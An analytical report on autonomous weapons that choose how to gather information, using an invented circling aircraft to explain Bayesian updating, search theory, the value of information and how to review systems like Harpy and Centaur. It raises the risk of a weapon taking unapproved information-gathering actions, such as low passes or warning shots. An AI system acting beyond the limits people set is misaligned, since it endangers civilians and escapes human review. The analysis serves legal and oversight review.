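# Autonomous weapons that choose what information to gather: methods, legal duties and risks

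## Background: how a machine senses, believes and acts

Some weapons use software both to process sensor data and to decide where to point a camera, how close to fly, when to switch on a radar and when to ask a person. Suppose an armed aircraft circling an area finds a vehicle that may be a missile launcher or a civilian lorry. Its software puts the probability of a launcher at 0.8. The aircraft can attack, leave or look again.

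Of the aircraft's three options (attacking, leaving and looking again), only looking again can change the 0.8 estimate. If the aircraft attacked every vehicle at that figure, it would hit a lorry one time in five, and if it always left, it would let a launcher go four times in five. Another look uses fuel and time, the vehicle may drive off meanwhile, and a low pass may endanger people below. The aircraft can also gather more information in many ways, such as changing its angle, switching sensors or asking the operator, and the choice affects later decisions. A commander who approves a strike based on three photographs depends on how those three were chosen. Looking again therefore needs separate study, even though it sounds harmless.

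### Belief, and how an observation changes it

In the technical sense, a belief is the set of probabilities that a system assigns to the possible states of the world and updates after each observation. The term does not imply that the system has a mind or convictions. In this example, the vehicle is either a launcher or a lorry, and the system assigns these states probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Of all the vehicles that the software gives a 0.8 probability of being launchers, about 80 in 100 should turn out to be launchers. A recognition program may also produce a number between 0 and 1 when it compares an image with a target profile, which is the stored description a weapon uses to assess what it senses. That number is only a score, and should not be read as a probability until someone has checked it against outcomes.

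To see an update at work, picture a hundred vehicles like this one, eighty of them launchers and twenty lorries. The aircraft flies round to the side, where a long tube on the vehicle's bed would show. Suppose that in trials the camera reported a tube for 90% of launchers and also for 30% of lorries, since some lorries carry pipes. Then 72 of the launchers and 6 of the lorries would produce the report "tube". If that report comes, the vehicle is one of those 78, and the probability of a launcher rises to 72 in 78, or about 0.92. If the camera reports no tube, the vehicle is one of the other 22, of which 8 are launchers, and the probability drops to about 0.36. Written out for the first outcome, this is Bayes' rule:

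P(launcher, given "tube") = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.92

The two probabilities the machine could hold after the look, weighted by their 78% and 22% chances, average exactly 0.8, the same as its probability before the look. So nobody can plan an honest look in order to raise the probability. They can only choose looks that are likely to change it a lot, in either direction.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result is only as reliable as the inputs people choose. A mobile crane has a long boom but isn't on the list of possible states, so the software will divide all the probability between launcher and lorry. The 30% figure may be right on a motorway but wrong beside a building site, where half the lorries carry pipes. A second photograph from the same side adds little information, because whatever caused an error in the first will probably cause it again.

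The starting probability matters as much as the observation. In *Revisiting active perception*, Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2017) imagine a program that recognises knives in images with 90% success. That may be enough for someone searching a picture archive, but a robot that acted on the results would handle the wrong object one time in ten, so they would use the program, at best, to suggest where a knife might be. Even nine correct results in ten is optimistic, because that share depends on how common knives are. If 10 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers and the rest are lorries, a program that recognises 90% of the launchers but mistakes 10% of the lorries for launchers will flag 9 launchers and 99 lorries, and be right one time in twelve. The 0.8 in the invented case therefore depends on an assumption about how many launchers are in the area, and a reviewer should ask who supplied that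 assumption.

### Acting in order to learn

An information action is anything a system does mainly to learn something, such as turning a camera, moving closer, sending a radar pulse or asking an operator. The word "mainly" is necessarily loose, because the flight path that brings a camera closer may also bring the weapon into range. Some information actions also disturb what the system is examining. In *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics*, Bajcsy (1989) described a robot that had to find out which objects in a heap would come apart. She held that vision generally could not settle this without much prior knowledge, so the robot pushed and pulled at the heap with its arm.

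Active information gathering means choosing such actions according to what is still uncertain, instead of taking in whatever the sensors deliver. Engineers also call a sensor "active" if it sends out energy and measures what comes back, as radar and sonar do, though "emitting sensor" is a clearer name. Bajcsy pointed out that a passive sensor, which only receives, can be used actively if the system changes its settings or position according to a strategy. For example, a camera emits no energy, but it is active in Bajcsy's sense when the aircraft carries it to the far side of the vehicle because the view from the near side did not show what the vehicle was. A radar that sweeps the full circle every few seconds, whatever it has detected, is active only in the engineers' sense. A single radar pulse aimed at the vehicle to find out what it is would be active in both senses. Anyone drafting rules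 should distinguish the two, because a ban on emissions would not restrict how a system chooses to use a camera.

The seminal paper in robotics is Bajcsy's "Active Perception" of 1988, which, as quoted by Bajcsy and colleagues, defined the subject as "a problem of an intelligent data acquisition process". She distinguished it from simple control theory because the feedback uses interpreted data and prior knowledge of the scene as well as the raw signal. An earlier machine, Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972, could already plan how to use its cameras, range-finders and bumpers for a given task. The mathematical forerunner is older and came from the military. Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, traces it to Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in the US Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group, who had established many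 of its basic concepts by the spring of 1942. The wartime report was still confidential when Koopman (1957), in *The Theory of Search*, published a reworked version of one chapter. According to INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, the work was not brought together for the public until his 1980 book.

Search theory starts from a map divided into cells. Each cell has a prior probability of containing the target, and a detection function gives the chance that a certain amount of effort will find a target that is there. Effort is limited, so the searcher has to decide where to use it. Suppose a submarine is in cell A with probability 0.7 and in cell B with probability 0.3, and one look at the correct cell has a 0.6 chance of finding it. The first look goes to A. If it finds nothing, A's weight falls to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, while B's stays at 0.3. Rescaled to sum to 1, these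 become probabilities of 0.48 and 0.52, so the next look should go to B. The circling aircraft runs the same loop of belief, choice, observation and new belief.

Such a search usually aims to maximise the probability of detection. Richardson distinguishes this from surveillance, where someone needs a good estimate to act on later and detection along the way does not count as success. For surveillance among moving targets and false contacts, when nobody knows in advance when the action will come, he proposed allocating effort to minimise expected entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty. The aircraft's problem is closer to surveillance, because it has already found the vehicle and only needs to identify it. A lorry that looks like a launcher is a false target, and in 1986 Richardson still listed false targets among the areas where search theory needed the most work.

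Bajcsy and colleagues have since turned the robotics idea into a test. An agent perceives actively if it knows why it wishes to sense, then chooses what to perceive, and determines how, when and where to do so. The "why" matters most, since they concede that virtually any intelligent agent meets at least one part of the test. It is an expectation that the agent's present state generates and that the agent can check, such as that a tube should be visible from the side if the vehicle is a launcher. That expectation determines what to look at (the vehicle's bed), where to look from (a point to the north), how to look (including the zoom setting) and when (before the vehicle reaches the tunnel). A camera that pans back and forth on a timetable fails the test, even if it happens to catch the tube, because Bajcsy and colleagues exclude any fixed, pre-specified control loop.

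### Weapons and the targeting sequence

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can "select and engage targets" with no need for an operator to step in again. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they need no further input from the operator. The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the new text drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change is smaller than it looks. According to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the 2012 wording was widely used in international debate because there was no agreed definition.

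A semi-autonomous weapon, under the same directive, is one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank those selected and time the shot. The two categories differ in who selects the target, so a weapon could choose every observation it makes and still be semi-autonomous. In the invented case, the aircraft is semi-autonomous if an operator studies the images and orders an attack on this particular vehicle. It is autonomous if the operator only told it to attack launchers of a certain model anywhere in the area, because the Department of Defense does not count a type of vehicle as a specific target group. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, whether or not they are autonomous. It would therefore not cover a surveillance drone, considered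 on its own, that chose the photographs another aircraft later relied on to attack. Someone who reviews only what these definitions cover may miss much of the information gathering.

A loitering munition is an expendable armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target or its flight ends; the Israeli Harpy is a fielded example. Not every loitering munition is autonomous, since an operator may fly one by remote control and pick the target on a screen. The invented aircraft would update its belief in the same way whether it was a loitering munition or a reusable drone armed with a missile. However, a reusable drone that holds fire can fly home, while a munition that cannot be recovered is lost whether or not it attacks, so its designers have a reason to set a low value on waiting.

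Military staffs divide all this into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means noticing something that may be a target, and fixing means establishing where and what it is. Tracking means following it as it moves. Targeting means deciding whether to attack and with what, engaging is the attack itself, and assessing means determining what the attack did. The phrase grew out of a 1996 prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, and "engage" and "assess" were added later (*Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000).

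Most of this "kill chain", as soldiers commonly call it, consists of gathering information, and a mistake in an early step affects the later ones. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes an example from 7 April 2003. At about 2 p.m. Saddam Hussein was supposedly in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a large crater. American soldiers captured Saddam alive that December. Either the sighting was wrong or he had left in time, and completing the last two steps faster could not have made up for that.

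### How to look, and what to ask

Machines already choose how to look, within limits that people set. This is different from choosing what question to ask and which means of answering it are acceptable. In an example from Bajcsy and colleagues, a robot making a Greek salad needs a knife to cut the cucumber. It scans the table and sees none, so it moves to another viewpoint or shifts a few things, and finds the knife behind the bowl. The robot chose how to search, but somebody else decided that it should make a salad and assumed that it was allowed to move anything on the table.

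The assumptions are harder to make for the vehicle. The aircraft's belief covers only whether the vehicle is a launcher or a lorry. With enough looks, the 0.8 may rise to 0.99, but that number would not account for a family sheltering behind the vehicle, because nobody included the family among the possible states. The law requires an attacker to find out more than the type of vehicle. The means of gathering information raise a separate difficulty. Flying past at rooftop height, searching the street's phone traffic or firing a shot nearby to see who runs might each distinguish a launcher from a lorry faster than another photograph would. If the program weighs only fuel and time against the information gained, nothing in its criteria would favour the photograph.

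## Finding out what the system itself chooses

The circling aircraft can fly past at rooftop height only if its design allows it. Its designers may have fixed a minimum height, or the flight software may be able to adjust height to get a better view. The term "autonomous search" could describe both versions, so to tell them apart a reviewer has to ask, for each information action, who fixed the options, what criterion the system uses to choose among them, and what it cannot do. "Cannot" should mean that the hardware or software prevents the action, since an instruction in a manual is a weaker limit.

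An action counts as a choice only if the system had an alternative and what it had already sensed affected which action it took. A camera that pans on a timetable makes no choices, because what it senses doesn't affect where it points.

### The choices, from narrow to wide

1. Sensor setting. The aircraft might zoom in on the vehicle or change from daylight to infrared. The camera's manufacturer fixed these options. The criterion could be the sharpness of the image, or how well each setting separated launchers from lorries in trials. No setting will show the side of the vehicle that faces away.

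2. Direction. If the camera stays on the vehicle, it isn't watching the road, where a bus may be coming. The reviewer should ask whether the criterion gives any weight to the road.

3. Position. From the north the aircraft could see the vehicle's bed, but getting there uses fuel and may take it over houses. Planners can fix an area and a minimum height, and the software then picks a point inside those limits. If nobody set a minimum height, the rooftop pass is among the options.

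4. Whether to emit. A radar pulse could measure the vehicle through cloud, but anyone with a suitable receiver may notice it. The reviewer needs to know whether the software can switch the radar on by itself and whether an operator can lock it off.

5. Whether to consult other machines, databases or people. Another drone may have a better view, and the operator may know that a building firm uses the street. The options depend on which links and permissions somebody granted. The criterion for asking matters just as much: a program that asks the operator only when its probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6 will never ask about a vehicle at 0.8.

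6. Whether to do something to the object to see how it responds. The mildest form is a radio challenge. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm whose 2017 survey covered 381 military systems, missile defences often carry equipment that challenges an approaching aircraft in this way. A reply can confirm a friend, but silence doesn't prove an enemy, because a friend's equipment may have failed. A shot fired nearby to see who runs belongs under the same heading, so the reviewer needs the complete list of permitted actions.

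7. Which question to pursue. The aircraft may be able to ask only "launcher or lorry?", or it may also be able to ask who is standing beside the vehicle. SIPRI found that existing systems could not detect whether civilians surrounded a target. It knew of one system that could recognise a surrender, a Samsung sentry robot, since retired, that looked for arms held high. That robot could check for surrender because its designers had put the question in.

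In each case the criterion may be a rule that an engineer wrote or one that the software learned from examples. In a 2026 report, ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, describes the American air-defence systems Aegis and Patriot as running on fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why an input led to an output. Nobody can read the rule inside a trained neural network in this way. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would not perform well on images of Russia or Germany. A reviewer can therefore learn a written criterion by reading it, but has to test a learned one under the conditions in which the weapon will operate. A traceable rule can still be a bad one, and ARI acknowledges that the older systems have had tragic accidents.

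### Phalanx, Harpy and SPICE-250

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended ships since 1980, has very little choice over what information to gather, and the closest it comes to such a choice is following an object's track. Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that during an engagement it searches, tracks, evaluates threats, fires and checks the result without operator input. SIPRI describes three tests that the control system applies to every object it tracks: whether the object is approaching, whether its predicted path would hit the defended point, and how fast it is moving. Phalanx fires only at objects that meet the first two conditions and whose speed is within a set range, which the crew can adjust by hand. The public descriptions don't mention Phalanx re-examining an object that fails a test. Radio challenges are uncommon on close-in guns of this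 kind, so Phalanx normally cannot ask an object to identify itself.

Harpy, the Israeli loitering munition, searches a much wider area. By the manufacturer's account, which Sari reports, a crew programs it before launch with an area and a library of signatures from hostile air-defence radars. It flies to the area, circles, and compares any radar emission it picks up with the library. If one matches, Harpy dives on the source, but it breaks off the attack if the emission stops before impact. The crew does not need to know where any radar is, or whether there is one. According to one account that Sari cites, the search can last up to two and a half hours.

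Harpy's flight is thus an information action in a way that Phalanx's tracking is not, because it carries the sensor to places where nobody has yet found a target. But its criterion is still narrow, because people chose the area and the one sign that counts. The description includes no other way of gathering evidence, such as flying around to see what is beside the radar, sending out its own pulse or questioning the crew.

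SPICE-250 is a guided bomb made by the Israeli firm Rafael, with a camera and automatic target recognition. In 2017 SIPRI reported that target recognition software compared sensor data with stored templates, that it had "no deliberative autonomy", and that developers had used machine learning for this purpose only in experiments. By June 2019 Rafael was advertising deep learning in SPICE-250. The company said the bomb learns the characteristics of a target type before the strike and compares them with its camera image as it approaches. SPICE-250 thus relies on learned visual features that only stand in for the type of target, unlike Harpy, whose criterion is the radar emission itself.

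According to Rafael, the pilot selects the target type during the flight and allocates a target to each weapon. The bomb can then home in by itself or under human supervision. The company said that the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find its own target, and that Rafael might add automatic selection of a second target later. The customer is therefore part of the answer to "who fixed the options", and the answer could differ between two air forces with the same bomb. Sari uses the weapon to examine how the legal duty of target verification divides between people and machine, and imagines a version that searches an area for several kinds of target and ranks what it finds. That version is an assumption made for the legal argument, not a description of what air forces now do with the bomb.

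### Systems reported in 2025 and 2026

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "last mile" autonomy from full mission autonomy. With last mile autonomy, people have already set the important parameters, and the machine completes the attack or takes over if the radio link fails. With full mission autonomy, the machine receives a broad goal and makes its own plan.

The Last Mile module from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones belongs to the first group. TAF says that it allows precise targeting when communication fails, under electronic attack, or when the target moves. On that description, the module has to keep the target in view and steer towards it, which gives it some control over direction and position. Because it takes over when it can no longer consult the operator, a reviewer should find out what it does if the object in view looks different from close up.

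The German firm Helsing has gone much further with Centaur, a program it tested on a Saab Gripen-E fighter against a second Gripen with a human pilot. Centaur had full control of flight and air combat, while a person on board supervised. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, and Helsing says Centaur can gather decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. A fighter's position affects what its sensors can see, so software that flies the aircraft also influences what information it receives next. The published account does not distinguish manoeuvres that served to gather information from those that served to win, and because the program's behaviour is learned, its designers might also struggle to do so.

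Two aircraft in development, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat and the Turkish Kizilelma, are expected to fly as "wingmen" under the direction of a human pilot. Wood and colleagues list target identification, navigation and damage assessment among the jobs that software might do on such aircraft. These are possibilities for the whole class, not tested features of either aircraft. Because the aircraft are designed to cooperate, each could in principle also use data from another's sensors or send the pilot a question.

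Wood and colleagues suggest that swarms of small drones may not be far off. SIPRI's survey describes four ways of controlling a swarm, and the method used determines where a reviewer would find the criterion. Suppose five drones are near the suspicious vehicle and one of them should go and look. Under central control, a single planner sends one, which needs a lot of bandwidth and fails if communication fails. In a hierarchy, squad leaders pass the order down. If the drones decide by consensus, they vote or hold an auction, so the criterion is in the bidding rule, for example that the drone with the shortest flight wins. In the fourth method, each drone only reacts to its neighbours, as birds in a flock do. No line of code then specifies which drone will look at the vehicle, so a reviewer can find out only by testing the whole group.

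Most of what the public knows about the newer systems comes from the companies that sell them. SIPRI looked for three independent sources for each system but often had difficulty finding them. Wood and colleagues concede that secrecy forces anyone writing on the subject to make some educated guesses. They also show that a maker's figure can convey little. Hanwha Aerospace's Cheongeom anti-tank missile uses an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 images, which they calculate would last between 3.7 and 9.25 hours if played as film. Well-chosen stills could be more useful than the same number of film frames, but the total doesn't show how varied the images were. A maker's statement is fair evidence of which options a system offers, but weak evidence of how well it uses them. In the table, "none described" means only that public accounts do not mention any.

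| System | Information choices left to it in use | What people fixed beforehand | Limits and gaps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Direction, in so far as it follows a track | The three tests and the speed band | Second look at a rejected object: none described | Long service; accounts in SIPRI and Sari |
| Harpy | Position, within its area | The area and the library of radar signatures | Looks for one kind of sign; questions to the crew: none described | Mainly the maker's account, reported by Sari |
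| SPICE-250 | Recognising its target on approach | Target type, allocated target, policy on second targets | Free search of an area is Sari's assumption | Maker's account, reported by Sari |
| TAF Last Mile module | Direction and position while following a target | The target and the conditions for taking over | May have no operator to ask | Maker's claim, reported by Wood and colleagues |
| Centaur | Position, as part of air combat | The task and the training rewards | Purpose of each manoeuvre unclear | Company's report of a flight test, in Wood and colleagues |
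| Ghost Bat and Kizilelma | Possibly position and consulting other aircraft | The pilot's direction; further limits not described | In development | Makers' aims, reported by Wood and colleagues |
| Swarms of small drones | Possibly which drone looks where | The planner, bidding rule or reaction rule | A prospect rather than a fielded system | General accounts in SIPRI and Wood and colleagues |

None of the descriptions credits a system with choosing its own question, or with doing something to an object to see how it responds.

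### Collectors that plan from gaps in their information

An earlier forecast from inside the US Army did include a machine that chooses what information to gather. Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, writes mainly about software that protects military networks, but he first briefly describes the other "intelligent things" he expected on the battlefield between 2035 and 2050, including an information collector. He wrote that in 2018 people mostly steered drones and ground robots remotely or along set waypoints, and decided what data to collect, when, where and how. This work already burdened soldiers, and the number of machines was growing. He therefore expected future collectors to receive a mission and its intent and plan their own paths and data collection. They might plan together with other collectors, "based on gaps in available information", and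 would try to avoid detection as they moved.

Planning from gaps in the records is a larger step than planning a route, because a machine that decides which gap matters most has begun to choose which question to answer. If the circling aircraft's records show the vehicle's front but not its bed, the machine might plan a flight to the side. If they show the whole vehicle but not how it got there, it might search old footage or ask another unit.

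Some of the simpler capabilities Kott describes already exist. In 2017 SIPRI described the MQ-4C Triton, a large American surveillance drone, as able to plan its route, though an operator still set its speed, altitude and mission objective. Harpy searches for targets that nobody has located, and Centaur has flown a fighter in a test. Public accounts of these three systems do not mention them keeping a record of what they have yet to find out, or planning from one. Sari judged in 2026 that no existing system automates the whole of target selection, even at a headquarters with ample computing power and data. One obstacle is that the credibility of intelligence is hard to assess automatically, and a system that gathers information would need to assess it to know whether it had really filled a gap in what it knows. Armed forces may have more capable systems than they disclose, but on the public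 evidence machines can plan how to reach a place and how to search it, while people still choose what to find out.

### Assessing one capability at a time

One weapon can have a fixed search pattern, a learned camera controller and an optional link to an operator, so a single verdict on whether it is "autonomous" is of little use to a reviewer. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes assessing the capabilities instead. People usually class weapons by their munition, means of delivery or purpose, and autonomy can be added to almost any of them. The label "autonomous" also doesn't indicate how dangerous a capability is. Few people object to a robot that plans its own path, while facial recognition for finding human targets is deeply controversial.

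One proposal is to keep two kinds of database. A public, international database would describe each capability under four headings, covering its name and technical description, intended uses, programming techniques and known risks. The developer of each military system would keep a fuller database, probably confidential, with eleven headings. It would also cover the system's internal and external components and include questions for each stage from design through procurement, testing and training to deployment. The proposal is modelled on aviation, where investigators of a collision trace the fault back through the whole life of the aircraft and the people who worked on it.

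Their worked example is facial recognition. The public entry distinguishes between a weapon that fires when it recognises one particular person, one that picks a person out in a public place, and one that targets everybody with some characteristic, such as wearing glasses. The entry for an individual system also covers whether the system can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering, and whether it can assess the person's surroundings.

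Capabilities that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Reviewers might approve the circling aircraft's camera control, low flight and vehicle recognition individually, although in combination they make the rooftop pass possible. Conn and colleagues anticipate this by including questions in their fuller database about the risks of pairing capabilities and how they interact in tests, but the answers will cover only the combinations that somebody thought to try. A more important weakness for information gathering is that none of the eleven headings specifically covers which observations a system can choose between, or by what criterion, so a developer could fill in all of them without giving this information. Conn and colleagues call their categories a starting point, and a list of these choices would fit under the technical description. Their approach would at least cover decision-support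 software, which may contribute to many deaths, and the unarmed surveillance drone that the American directive leaves out.

### Whether the machine chooses at all

Some governments and experts object to the word "choose" because, in their view, the machine only applies criteria that people gave it, as when Harpy picks out a radar. In 2018 the United Kingdom told the Group of Governmental Experts, where states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, that Phalanx can detect a target from parameters its controller has set but cannot detect and select one by its own reasoning. SIPRI's phrase about the lack of deliberative autonomy is consistent with this view. Conn and colleagues take no side on the word, but they warn that describing machines as acting without human intervention suggests "thinking machines" that launch attacks on their own.

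Sari answers that the human criteria determine the category of target but not the individual target. A crew that launches Harpy has decided to attack radars of certain types, but no one has decided to attack the particular radar that Harpy finds, which may have been unknown until then. He accepts that people do part of the selecting, since they define the category and build the profile. The case for real discretion is stronger for full mission autonomy, in which, as Wood and colleagues describe it, a system develops "a plan of attack of its own determination". Many plans may satisfy a broad goal, and the goal does not determine which one the system uses.

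Drafts from the Group of Governmental Experts show that the vocabulary is unsettled. In November 2024 the working text described systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. The chair removed "identify" in May 2025 because selecting includes it, but the word returned that December because several states regarded identifying as a separate step. Sari finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the debates, from a sensor detecting an object to a legal finding that the object is a military objective. Two delegations can therefore agree that "humans identify the target" while one means that people wrote the target profile and the other means that a person recognised the particular vehicle. The June 2026 text partly avoids the problem. A system still counts as autonomous if people defined the set or characteristics of possible targets, but not if they determined the specific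 target or group. Sari concludes that how tasks are divided between operator and system matters more than which verbs are used.

The dispute changes little for the narrower information choices. Both sides would give a reviewer the same account of a camera with three zoom settings and a rule for switching between them, and they would test it in the same way. This is largely true of direction, position and the use of radar if someone wrote down the options and the rule, but less true when the system learns the rule. Helsing's engineers chose the rewards for Centaur, but they may not have chosen, or been able to predict, where it would fly at a given moment.

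The disagreement starts to matter when a system can consult others. If the rule is "Ask the operator whenever the probability is below 0.9", a human has made the decision and the machine carries it out. A program that calculates whether an answer would be worth the delay may proceed without asking the operator, possibly in cases its designers did not foresee.

The dispute matters most for acting on the object and for choosing the question. Suppose the aircraft's only instruction is to find out what the vehicle is. A pass at rooftop height to see whether the driver runs would satisfy that instruction, even though no person had considered or approved it. Those who say that the machine executes human criteria would be right that a person set the criterion, but the criterion did not determine the act. The reviewer can ask the supplier for a complete list of the actions the system could take to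 gather information, without settling whether it "chooses" them. Judging by public descriptions, the lists for Phalanx and Harpy would be short. If a supplier cannot write a complete list, the people who set the criteria have left some of the decisions to the machine.

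## Deciding whether to look again and when to stop

A program that asks the operator only when the answer would justify the delay must estimate how much the answer is worth. Decision theory calls this the value of information, the expected gain from deciding after an observation instead of before it. The same measure applies to a radar pulse, a flight round the vehicle and a question over the radio, so a reviewer can compare them on one scale. The calculation also shows that another look sometimes makes an attack more likely.

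### What a look is worth

The calculation needs the current belief, the possible results of the look, the acts available afterwards, and a number for how good or bad each act would be in each state of the world. That number is a utility, and its average, weighted by probability, is the expected utility. The system first finds the act with the highest expected utility on its present belief. It then goes through the results the look might produce, updates the belief for each one, and finds the best act in each case. The value of information is the average over those results minus what the system could expect if it acted at once:

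Value of information = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z) × max<sub>a</sub> [Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s | z) U(a, s)] − max<sub>a</sub> [Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s) U(a, s)]

Here s is a state (launcher or lorry), a is an act (attack or hold fire), z is a result of the look, and U(a, s) is the utility of act a in state s. *Value of Information Analysis via Active Learning and Knowledge Sharing* (Zhang, Wang and Shafieezadeh, 2020) uses the same subtraction, with costs in place of gains, to decide whether to load-test a bridge. Collecting information is worthwhile if its value exceeds the cost of collecting it, and the best plan has the largest surplus of value over cost. If a look would remove all doubt, the formula gives the value of perfect information, and no observation can be worth more.

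Gathering more information is useful only if some possible result would change the decision. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a nuclear plant whose owner wants to renew its licence under stricter safety rules. A new study might change the risk estimate considerably but still be useless to the owner because it would lead to the same repairs. Another look is also useless if its result is equally likely whatever the facts are. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2020) describes a soldier who sees the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières helping someone and concludes that the person is a civilian. Because the charity also treats fighters, the soldier would be right only by luck.

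### The vehicle at 0.8 and at 0.95

To apply the formula to the circling aircraft, suppose a lawful hit on a launcher has a utility of 10, hitting a civilian lorry has a utility of −100, and holding fire has a utility of 0. If p is the probability that the target is a launcher, an attack has an expected utility of 10p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 100/110, or about 0.909. Suppose also that one look gives a positive result, "launcher", for 90% of launchers and 10% of lorries, and, for the moment, that looking carries no penalty.

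If the probability that the vehicle is a launcher is 0.8, an attack would be worth −12 on average, so the aircraft holds fire unless it looks again. Out of 100 such vehicles, the look gives a positive result for 72 launchers and 2 lorries. The aircraft attacks after a positive result, when the probability of a launcher is 72/74, or 0.973, and holds fire after a negative one, when it is 8/26, or 0.31. Attacking a launcher is worth 10 and attacking a lorry −100, so the look is worth (72 × 10 − 2 × 100) / 100, or 5.2, on average. A look that was always right would be worth 8.

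When the probability that a vehicle is a launcher is 0.95, an aircraft that cannot look again would attack at once, for an average gain of 4.5. If it looks first, it attacks only after a positive result. Out of 100 vehicles, it then attacks an average of 85.5 launchers and 0.5 lorries, missing 9.5 launchers but sparing 4.5 lorries. The average gain rises to 8.05, so the look is worth 3.55.

| Probability of a launcher beforehand | Without the look | With the look | Value of the look | Wrong attacks per 100 vehicles, without and with the look |
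|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Hold fire | Hold fire whatever the result | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.80 | Hold fire | Attack if positive | 5.2 | 0 and 2 |
| 0.95 | Attack | Attack if positive | 3.55 | 5 and 0.5 |
| 0.99 | Attack | Attack whatever the result | 0 | 1 and 1 |

With these values, a single look is worth something only if the starting probability is between about 0.526 and 0.989. It is worth most, about 7.3, at the break-even point of 0.909. A look has its highest information gain (the expected fall in uncertainty) at 0.5, where the system is most uncertain. But a single look there is worth nothing, because even a positive result raises the probability only to 0.9, just below the break-even point.

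Looking again can therefore lead to an attack as well as prevent one. If the software rates a civilian lorry at 0.95, looking again cuts the driver's chance of being attacked from 100% to 10%. If it rates the lorry at 0.8, looking again raises that chance from zero to 10%. The value of information is positive in both cases, so a reviewer can't use it to tell them apart. A supplier's assurance that the weapon "always looks again before it attacks" doesn't help either. The reviewer has to find out what the weapon would have done without looking again.

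The calculation at 0.8 is correct. Anyone who accepts the values it assigns to each outcome also accepts wrongly attacking two lorries in exchange for destroying 72 launchers. If the penalty for a wrong attack were 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even point would rise to 0.99. A single positive result would then no longer lead to an attack, so the same look would have no value.

### Good's theorem

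The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot lower expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the problem to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Someone betting on a horse could work out its chances from the jockey alone or from everything known about the race, and both probabilities may be correct relative to the evidence they use.

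The hundred vehicles illustrate Good's answer. Without the look, the aircraft has to treat them all alike. The look sorts them into 74 with positive results and 26 with negative results, and the aircraft can choose an act for each group separately. If it chose the same act for both groups, it would do as well as if it had not looked, so choosing the best act for each group can't be worse. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, compares this to letting each American state adopt the tax system that suits it best instead of imposing one on the whole country. The gain is more than zero whenever no single act is best for every possible result.

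Others found the argument before Good. According to Torsell, Frank Ramsey had set out a similar proof in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954. Good acknowledged that Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) had discussed the value of sample information. He also extended his argument to evidence that someone already has, by treating a look at a record as an observation. An aircraft with unexamined footage of the street in its memory could therefore get another look using very few resources by analysing that footage, and should do so before making a low pass.

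The proof is valid, but its assumptions can easily fail for a weapon. A look is free only if it takes no time, costs no money and forfeits no opportunity, and few looks from a circling aircraft meet that condition. Ahmed and Salow stress that the observation must also not affect anything that the success of an act depends on. A pass that frightens the driver into moving the vehicle next to a school would break this condition. The proof also assumes that the system is right about how likely each result is in each state, which would be false if an opponent shaped the evidence.

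Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees a gain only on average, as calculated from the system's own probabilities. With a starting probability of 0.8 that a vehicle is a launcher, the aircraft attacks after a positive result because its calculation uses a false-positive rate of 10% for lorries. If the true rate beside a building site is 40%, the aircraft attacks 8 lorries and 72 launchers in every 100 vehicles, and the average result is −0.8. Not looking would have given a better result, even though the calculation includes no penalty for looking. With these values, looking becomes harmful once the false-positive rate for lorries exceeds 36%.

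The proof also assumes that whoever acts on the result uses the same beliefs and utilities as the calculation. If the software gives a vehicle a 0.3 probability of being a launcher, a positive result should raise that to only 0.79, and the aircraft should still hold fire. An operator who attacks whenever the screen shows "launcher" would attack 27 launchers and 7 lorries in every 100 such vehicles, at an average loss of 4.3. Not looking would again have been better. The screen would have to show the updated probability, or at least make clear that the result does not justify an attack.

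Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception, in which an observer glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. The observer can place the hand only to within one position on either side. If the hand is at 53, a glance narrows it to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the evidence favours "even", although the hand is at an odd position. A glance favours the wrong answer in the same way wherever the hand points. Someone offered bets on odd and even at 60 cents each, paying a dollar, would therefore buy the losing bet every time after a glance. The example works only if the observer can't tell exactly what the glance showed, since otherwise they could identify the hand's position as the middle of the three. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether perception is like that.

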